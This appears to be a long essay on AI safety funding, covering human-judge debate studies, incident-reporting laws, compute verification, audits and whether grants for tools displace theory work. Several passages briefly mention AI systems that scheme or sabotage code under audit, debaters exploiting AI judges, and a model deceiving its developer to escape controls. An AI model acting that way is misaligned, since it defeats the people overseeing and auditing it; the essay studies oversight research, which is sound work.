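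How many judgements a study needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, the approximate number in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers. To tell 60% from 50%, a researcher needs 384 people in each group, or 768 in all. To tell 55% from 50% takes about 3,120. The table applies these numbers to three kinds of judge, each of whom gives one judgement. The specialists are hypothetical, at $75 an hour.

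| Judges | Cost per judgement | To detect a 10-point difference | To detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, 15 minutes | $5 | $3,840 | $15,600 |
| Members of the public, 48 minutes | $15 | $11,520 | $46,800 |
| Specialists, 4 hours | $300 | $230,400 | $936,000 |

For members of the public, these sums are small beside the $800,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded for the Illinois hacking benchmarks. The researchers' time probably costs more. In Carro and colleagues' group discussions, for example, a researcher had to coordinate each chat room. Discussion after a debate brought no measurable benefit, while voting was cheaper and did at least as well. The team combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate separately, and weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

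Studies with specialists can cost as much as a large benchmark. The Alignment Project wanted research on people who audit the work of AI systems that may be scheming, for instance by looking for sabotage in unfamiliar code. Suppose one item in 200 is suspicious and each takes three minutes to check. An auditor would need 100 hours to see ten suspicious items, which costs $7,500 at $75 an hour, and 30 auditors would cost $225,000. The researcher can't save money by adding more sabotage, because the study is partly meant to test whether people can keep paying attention when nearly everything they see is fine.

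### Why researchers use AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, almost 150 for every human one. AI judges don't need recruiting and answer in seconds. The saving is even larger when debate is part of a model's training. Paying people $5 per debate to judge 100,000 debates would cost half a million dollars, and the training would have to wait for them to read each one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and often impossible to collect during training, but warns that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

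AI judges can be a poor guide to how people would respond to a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Both models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did. Debaters may also learn to exploit an AI judge. This happened in a 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues describe, although training with a weaker AI judge also improved accuracy on mathematical problems. The experiment doesn't show how easily a debater could learn to exploit people.

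Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human judges. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and gave one side one of four tricks: an early claim that frames the case, a logical fallacy, unnecessary jargon or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), though none of the four had a clear effect by itself. The team kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work. Having AI judges screen many candidates cheaply and people judge those that remain seems a good way to divide the labour.

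Small funders can afford studies like these. Carro and colleagues thank a Brazilian centre for AI governance and the Kairos Pathfinder Program for funding their project, and they paid for some of their AI model use with credits won at an event in Zurich. None of these is among the field's large philanthropic funders. Critics could take this as evidence of neglect, but it also shows that a team can test a central idea in AI safety on hundreds of people without a large grant.

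In 2025 the UK's Alignment Project asked for more ambitious work. It wanted tests of cross-examination, which OpenAI researchers had proposed in 2020 as a remedy for ambiguous language, and human trials of prover-estimator debate, a newer design meant to deal with arguments whose flaws are hard to find. The first round drew over 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners' fields include cognitive science, but none of the three projects the institute describes in detail is an experiment on human judges.

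The UK AI Security Institute originally expected to open another funding round in summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty matters more for human studies than for a one-off benchmark. A shared service for oversight researchers might include a few thousand participants with known expertise, software for live debates, questions checked by specialists and staff who handle ethics approval. A funder could put all of that in a contract, but participants leave and staff find other jobs if the money stops for a year.

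Studies can also become outdated quickly. By the time Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, Anthropic had much stronger models than Claude Opus 4.5. With a standing pool, researchers could repeat the same experiment within weeks of a new model's release.

A pool wouldn't solve the hardest problem, which is that nobody can yet observe people supervising AI systems that far exceed human experts. Researchers approximate this with a method called sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with an AI system on a task too hard for the non-expert alone, and an expert then judges how well they did. The method fails when no expert can judge the answer. Researchers then have to argue that what worked on easier tasks will also work on harder ones, which no contract can guarantee.

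### Incident reports and the laws that require them

Regulators need tools to apply a law once it passes, so lobbying can't replace governance tooling, even if advocates are right that funders prefer research to lobbying. Incident databases are the simplest such tool. The public AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects reports of harm from AI, largely from news coverage. A funder can easily check that the database exists and is growing, but its counts are hard to interpret. If a database records 40 incidents one year and 80 the next while the use of AI triples, recorded incidents per use have fallen by a third. The increase could also be due only to greater interest from journalists.

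Laws supply some of the missing definitions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents to include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

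These laws make the goal of learning from accidents specific enough to serve as a fairly complete product specification. A reporting tool must include a field for each fact the states require, record when the company discovered the incident, and calculate each deadline. If a company discovers a reportable incident at noon on 1 March 2027, the report is due in New York by noon on 4 March and in California by 16 March. A tester who knows nothing about AI could enter that incident and check whether the tool sends both reports in time.

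The laws also give developers a commercial reason to pay for such a tool, since failing to report risks a fine, and the states have to pay for a way to receive the reports. Philanthropists are more useful for what the laws leave out. California keeps individual reports out of public records and plans to publish anonymised summaries, which may be too general for a researcher who wants to reconstruct an incident. The law also might not cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face if nobody is hurt. That could depend on whether the agents deceived their own developer, and on what their test was designed to provoke. A public database of near misses would help multi-agent researchers too, since they need real cases to check their simulations against. But companies would have to volunteer embarrassing information, and a grant can't make them do that.

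Federal policy has created less demand of this kind. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. A company can satisfy a voluntary commitment in more ways than a legal deadline, so toolmakers learn less from it about what to build. The White House also has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI, but Hiscott and colleagues reported in August that it had decided not to release the framework publicly, so outside toolmakers can't build to it.

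### Verifying computing use

SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing used in training, so applying the law requires measuring it. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 30,000 such chips about 96 days. The company can calculate the total number of operations from its own logs. A regulator or foreign government that doesn't trust the company needs other evidence.

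Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model during training. The developer later hands over a record of the whole run, and an inspector repeats randomly chosen segments and checks that the results match the fingerprints. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

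1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. Another idea is to locate a chip by timing its replies to a server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

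An engineer can specify much of this precisely, including how often the system may miss a violation or raise a false alarm. A small team could build the software in a year or two, but features built into chips can only be added in a new chip design, which usually takes several years. Those features also have to withstand tampering by companies or governments with a great deal to gain. Philanthropists have paid for some of the early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, ran a separate funding round for chip-based safeguards in 2024. But SB 53 doesn't require inspections like these, and until a law or treaty does, a working system may have no customers.

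### Two kinds of audit

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can ask for the test's date, method and results. This job is easy to describe and needs only ordinary tools, such as secure access to the models, protected records and a standard checklist, though these can be expensive and companies may resist giving outsiders access.

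A more important question is whether the promised tests are enough. A company could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model because the framework overlooked a danger or set a threshold too high. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards, but AI auditors have no comparable standard for how much evidence of safety is enough, and the science needed to write one is incomplete. A legislature can set a deadline for an audit, but that won't establish what counts as a safe result. If funders pay only for checklists, companies may get good at passing audits that miss the main risks.

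### What a funder could order today

The obstacles differ within each field as much as between fields.

| Need | Could a funder specify it now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent environment that runs and records | Yes | Computing costs |
| Score for a simulated society | No | Disagreement about what outcome is good |
| Evidence that simulated results transfer | Partly | Companies hold the records of real deployments |
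| Pool of participants from the public | Yes | Interruptions in funding |
| Studies with specialist auditors | Yes | Pay for experts |
| Test of human supervision beyond expert level | No | Nobody can mark the answers |
| Incident reporting tool | Yes, where a law defines the incident | Secrecy, and incidents outside the definition |
| Verification of computing use | Mostly | Slow hardware development and no legal requirement |
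| Audit against a company's own promises | Yes | Access to models and records |
| Audit of whether those promises are enough | No | No agreed standard of evidence |

Legibility bias could explain a shortage of money for the three needs marked "No". Funders can still pay for work that makes these needs more specific. For example, they could give five teams the same recordings of a simulated market, ask each team to propose a way to score them, and study the cases where the scores differ. That would cost far less than building five environments.

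A funder who overvalued products that are easy to check should also want to fund most of the others. A participant pool, for example, has a size, a price and a delivery date that can be checked, and at about $5 a judgement it would be cheaper to use than many benchmarks are to build. If funders have neglected participant pools, the more likely reasons are that they have to keep paying for them every year, too few people are available to run them, and AI judges are convenient.

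## Whether money for tools draws money and people away from other work

A tool can be worth its price and still leave other work worse off. A grant for a benchmark might use up money that would otherwise have paid for theory, or pay a programmer who would otherwise have run studies with human participants. The benchmark might also influence what later researchers study, since they tend to choose experiments for which software already exists. These effects can occur separately. If a funder has more money than it can spend, paying for a software library takes no grant away from theorists, but the library could still change what later researchers study.

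### What the next grant pushes out

Suppose a funder has $10 million for the year and more good applications than it can afford. It ranks them and funds them from the top until the money runs out. If a new $1 million benchmark ranks near the top, the lowest-ranked project that would have been funded loses its grant. The field loses the value of that project, which may be far less than the value of the best theory proposal. If the benchmark is worth 4 units of progress and the displaced project is worth 3, the field gains 1. The displaced project may well be another tool, especially if tools make up most of the list.

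If the funder pays for every project above a fixed standard and still has money left in December, the extra $1 million benchmark doesn't displace any other project that year. It leaves $1 million less for later years, which reduces future AI safety funding only if the donor would have spent that money on AI safety.

A funder can also run out of staff time before it runs out of money. The benchmark and theory project described earlier cost the same and had expected values of 4 and 5 units. Suppose a funder has 200 staff days a year and needs 10 to judge a benchmark and 25 to judge a theory project. It could judge 20 benchmarks, worth 80 units in total, or eight theory projects, worth 40. It should start with benchmarks, even though each theory project is worth more per dollar, and turn to theory once the next benchmark is worth less than 2 units. Until then, every five benchmarks take up the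 time that two theory projects would have needed, so theorists would lose grants to tools even though the funder was using its staff well.

This last case comes closest to the largest funder's situation in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, and expects the figure for 2026 to be about six times as large. Its budget was not strictly fixed before 2026 either, since Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had no firm ceiling and Favaloro had found surprisingly few projects ready for funding. But Coefficient Giving now expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the work it considers most important. It also thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. So some good work loses out, mainly because grantmakers' attention is limited. Hazell's estimate of the number of grantmakers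 suggests that other funders face the same limit.

Coefficient Giving has tried to relieve the pressure by shortening its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This should help all kinds of projects, but it could help tools most. If the new procedure saved five days on every investigation in the example, a benchmark's yield per day of staff time would rise from 0.4 units to 0.8, while a theory project's would rise only from 0.2 to 0.25. Investigators spend most of their time on a theory proposal trying to understand it, and simpler approval doesn't reduce that time.

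Smaller programmes still run out of money. For example, grantmaking.ai couldn't fund most of the applications its reviewers endorsed, so any extra grant for a software library would have taken money from another endorsed project.

### If AI shares fall

The growth depends heavily on how well AI companies do. Stan (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers every cause, and Berger made it conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with the value of those companies.

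In October, Austin Chen of Manifund asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). One person passed on Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortunes support the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, also have a lot of money invested in AI.

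Displacement could return quickly if AI shares fell. A hypothetical funder gives away $1 billion a year, holds 60% of its wealth in AI shares and has already promised $400 million of next year's budget to existing grantees. If those shares fell by 80%, its wealth would fall by 48%. A proportional cut would reduce its budget to $520 million, leaving $120 million for new grants instead of $600 million, a drop of 80%. If many of the promises made during the boom were for running tools, theorists applying for new grants would be losing money directly to tools.

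One of Chen's respondents thought the fall might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is plausible if the technology has stalled, but share prices can also collapse while it keeps improving. A funder worried about this could put money aside for upkeep now, or favour work that stays useful after the grant ends, such as proofs, which don't need a server to be maintained.

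### Where the people go

Funding can grow sixfold in two years, but the number of experienced researchers can't grow that fast. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider bigger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for talent. A theory group could therefore lose a mathematician to a well-paid evaluation team even if no funder had ever refused the group a grant. A bigger budget wouldn't help much if funders raised the salaries that both employers could offer the same person.

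Tools can also bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, as TransformerLens did by giving newcomers an easy way to start, so theory's share of researchers can fall even if no theorist leaves. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety and 20 of them are theorists. A good library attracts 50 newcomers and persuades two theorists to switch. Theory's share falls from 20% to 12%, but it would have fallen to about 13% even if no theorist had switched. To measure displacement, a researcher has to count the people who switched rather than compare shares.

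Fellowships are a good place to look for this effect because they train many of the people who enter the field. In December 2026, Garg examined which kinds of research the field prioritises when it trains newcomers, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. These included mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model.

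A project can have several labels, so any percentage from such a count depends on whether it is a share of projects or of labels. SPAR's *Research Projects* (2026) lists 137 projects for the spring round. One, on detecting the internal signs of deception and power-seeking in AI agents, is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If 40 of the 137 projects had the interpretability label and every project had two labels, interpretability would appear in 29% of projects but make up 15% of labels. Projects and streams are also different units, since a mentor's stream may take several fellows, and a list of projects doesn't show how many people joined each one.

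A more basic problem is that the lists record what mentors offer, so they don't show what fellows wanted to work on. A fellow who joins an interpretability project may have wanted to do theory and found no mentor, or may have come to AI safety because of interpretability. Garg describes a project as more like a bet than a menu, which fairly describes the mentor's side. Someone who advises applicants to these programmes guesses that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do experimental work, and that most fellowship teams do too. If so, a fellowship that matched the field's existing mix of work would offer newcomers few places to do theory, whatever funders preferred.

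Governance and advocacy may lose out more than theory does. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that nearly all entry programmes are for researchers, although people in the field broadly agree that research is not its most neglected career. If so, these programmes risk turning future lobbyists into researchers, and moving places from interpretability to agent foundations would not prevent this.

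### The experiment with a library

The claim about steering has better evidence, though most of it comes from outside AI safety. The closest study is by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell at MIT, who interviewed 23 people about free machine-learning software. They compare PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, with FastDownward, an automated planning tool that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. PyTorch users can usually find the answer to a problem with one web search, while FastDownward users may struggle to install the program and then have to ask for help on a specialist forum.

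Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found in interviews that small differences in convenience moved people from one neural-network library, TensorFlow, to another, PyTorch. They infer that convenience also affects which problems researchers choose, and that good software has therefore encouraged more work on neural networks than scientific merit alone would explain. They add that jobs reinforce the pattern. A search of one recruitment site found over 15,000 openings that mentioned deep learning and eight that mentioned automated planning.

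Switching between two libraries for the same job is a much smaller step than giving up a research problem, so inferring one from the other is a stretch. All of Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's interviewees used one of the three main neural-network libraries, so none had stayed with planning because the tools didn't matter. Neural networks also attracted good software partly because they worked so well, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to separate this technical advantage from the advantage of better software.

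### Rubies and diamonds

Economists have tested a related kind of steering in an experiment that let them control what people knew. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) begins with a model in which several people search among projects of unknown value. Each person chooses one project in each of two rounds and keeps the combined value of both choices. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth, and copying someone else's choice doesn't reduce the project's value.

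In one of their examples, five people each choose among five projects on two turns. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6. Trying an unknown project instead yields 3.6 on average, a loss of 2.4 on the first turn. It also gives a 20% chance of finding a 15 and gaining an extra 9 on the second turn, which is worth 1.8. Because the expected gain is smaller than the loss, all five choose the known project twice and finish with 12 each. If they had all agreed to try the other four projects first and then switch to the best one available, they would have averaged about 14.9. With no information at all, they would have explored and averaged about 14.6. Knowing the value of one project left everyone worse off, because each person hoped to benefit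 from the others' exploration without taking the first-turn loss.

People behaved much as the model predicts. Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 180 participants for an online game in which groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz (worth, for example, 1), a 20% chance of a ruby (6) and a 20% chance of a diamond (11). In some rounds the players could see in advance what one mountain held. When it held a ruby, the share of the other mountains they explored was 38.6 percentage points lower than among players with no information. In rounds with a diamond, they were 56% less likely to find it. Their total earnings were only about 5% lower, since a ruby is a decent prize. Revealing a topaz had no clear effect, and revealing a diamond greatly increased earnings.

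Competition weakened the effect. In another version, a mountain paid just the first three players who chose it, and the ruby reduced exploration by only about 20 points. When a mountain paid only one player, the ruby made no significant difference.

The same team looked for this pattern in four decades of research on the genetic causes of disease. When the best genetic lead for a disease before 2000 was middling, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than when all the early leads were weak. A middling lead delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. In 1982, for instance, a study linked Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol, to a gene called APOA1. Researchers pursued that gene and others of similar importance for years, and only in 1999 found that a different gene was the cause. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the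 colon, turned up nothing promising, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause by 1991.

Diseases with middling early leads might simply be harder. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to start with the human genes that mice share, because they can study those cheaply in mice. Whether those genes turn out to be weak or middling leads for a given disease is largely luck, and the result still held in this test.

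A laboratory mouse is shared infrastructure, so it is a fairly close parallel to a funded library. The mouse held research back only where it led to something moderately good, because researchers who found nothing in the cheap experiments looked elsewhere. By that reasoning, a tool that fails completely should hold a field back less than one that partly works. Sparse autoencoders may have held research back in this way for a few years, since they gave researchers enough interesting results to keep going, though nobody knows what the same people would have found without them.

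The size of the effect is hard to apply to AI safety for two reasons. Medical researchers can eventually confirm that a gene causes a disease, but there is no agreed way to recognise a solution to alignment, so nobody can measure how long a tool delayed it. The rewards may also differ. An AI safety researcher can get credit for the twentieth paper on a popular method, which resembles the game in which everyone could share the ruby. Based on the model, more people would probably explore if funders and journals gave much less credit for the twentieth paper than for the first.

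### Neglected genes and proteins

Biology also has large surveys of what scientists study, which cover ordinary tools more directly. In *Too Many Roads Not Taken* (2011), Aled Edwards and colleagues argued that about three-quarters of research on human proteins still concerned the 10% that scientists knew about before they mapped the genome. Researchers studying nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that includes many drug targets, concentrated on those for which they could get a good chemical probe, a small molecule that switches a particular protein on or off. Edwards and colleagues proposed making high-quality tools for the neglected proteins.

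The causation could run the other way, because chemists have more reason to make a probe for a protein that people already care about. If Edwards and colleagues are right, though, the complaint about tools in AI safety should be about which tools funders buy. A shared platform for debate experiments or a standing pool of participants would also steer newcomers, but towards work that critics think is neglected.

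Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict how much attention each human gene receives. They used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its protein cells produce. They trained a program on 90% of the genes and used it to rank the remaining 10% by number of publications. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Using just 15 features worked almost as well, and scientists had already suspected that all 15 made a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding the dates when researchers first described the matching genes in other animals raised the correlation to 0.81.

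A similar model predicted how the US National Institutes of Health divided its money among genes, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding thousands of facts about genes' roles in diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those facts alone gave a correlation of 0.43. So ease of study and past discoveries predicted funding better than medical relevance did. The 16% of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

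Predicting a pattern doesn't prove what caused it, and there was some reason to choose the popular genes. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show genetic signs of importance, but the gap in attention was much wider. For AI safety, the most uncomfortable finding may be that exploratory grants showed the same imbalance, even though they didn't require preliminary data. Asking for less evidence in advance was not enough to make scientists propose different genes. A funder who invites unusual theory may likewise get the usual proposals, as we would also expect from John Wentworth's account of researchers flinching from hard problems.

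Better tools don't always solve the problem either. Some modern experiments measure nearly every gene at once, so they don't favour well-known ones. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024), neglected genes are often among the hits in these experiments, but scientists drop them when they summarise and report the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* described the same pattern early in the pandemic. Genes that broad surveys had linked to the disease went unstudied unless they were already popular before it, although the researchers cautioned that follow-up work might still come. An AI safety group could likewise run a tool that examines everything inside a model and report only the findings that resemble those in earlier papers.

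AI safety changes direction much faster than genetics, which is a reason to doubt that its tools will lock it into one direction for decades. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The company had released its Gemma Scope tools only the year before, but having them did not stop the team from leaving that approach. The team changed its methods and goals but stayed in interpretability. Its members now choose problems partly by what they can do better than others, and a team's past tools are part of that advantage.

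### Novel proposals and patient money

Moving money out of tools would help unusual research only if funders then spent it on that research. In a study published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested how experts at a leading medical school treat novelty. They randomly assigned 142 researchers to score 15 proposals each, from a set of 150, without telling them who had written the proposals. They measured novelty by whether a proposal combined medical keywords that earlier papers had not combined. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and were also harsher on proposals close to their own field.

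Both results are relevant to theory. If AI safety reviewers behave in the same way, an original idea in agent foundations could lose to a conventional one even when no benchmarks are competing for the money. Hiring theorists to judge theory would make the scores more reliable but might also lower them, because specialists see more faults. The random assignment makes the finding about specialists strong evidence, at least for medicine. The finding about novelty is harder to interpret, because a new combination of keywords can be a bad idea that deserves a low score.

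Stoeger and colleagues recommend stable, long-term support for people who study the unknown. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues had studied the effects of such support in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They followed 73 biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose in the 1990s. The institute funds people rather than specified projects, in five-year terms, and tolerates early failure. The study compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and then relied on standard government grants, which are shorter and tied to a defined project. After statistical adjustment, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had about 35% more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had published before, and moved into new topics more often.

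A funder of risky theory should want this pattern of more failures and more large successes. But the institute picked scientists it expected to do well, rather than assigning them at random. They were already among the best in their field and ran laboratories that produced regular results. The comparison is encouraging for a new group such as Resolution, whose leader has a strong record, but it is much weaker evidence about an unknown theorist who wants three years to think. It also measures success by citations, which in AI safety could favour the popular work that critics object to.

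### Evidence that AI safety lacks

Nobody seems to have measured whether money for tools displaces other work in AI safety. A researcher could use Manifund's *Trace* to check whether theory grants fell after a large funding call for tools, but a fall would be hard to interpret without knowing which theory proposals funders had rejected at the same time. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which covers 18 research directions and 323 events since 2005, finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. A study that compared the year before a call with the year after could therefore miss the effect, or mistake a change that had started long before for a result of the call.

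Records of people are somewhat more promising. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* presents a dataset of more than 600 people who completed fellowships. It doesn't show how many still work in the field after one, two or three years, or what they would have done without a fellowship. Even 600 people may be too few to detect a shift away from other work. Suppose 10% of fellows would normally go into theory and a fellowship built around tools cuts this to 5%. By the formula used earlier for debate experiments, a researcher would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fellows would also have chosen their own projects, so a difference might reflect their existing interests.

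Funders have better evidence in their own files. Coefficient Giving knows which applicants to its 2023 call for benchmarks narrowly won and which narrowly lost. These two groups should be similar, so it could compare what they did next. If the people who narrowly lost built benchmarks anyway, or left for jobs at AI companies, the call took few people from neglected work. If many of them went into theory or human studies, and the winners did not, critics would have their first direct evidence of displacement.
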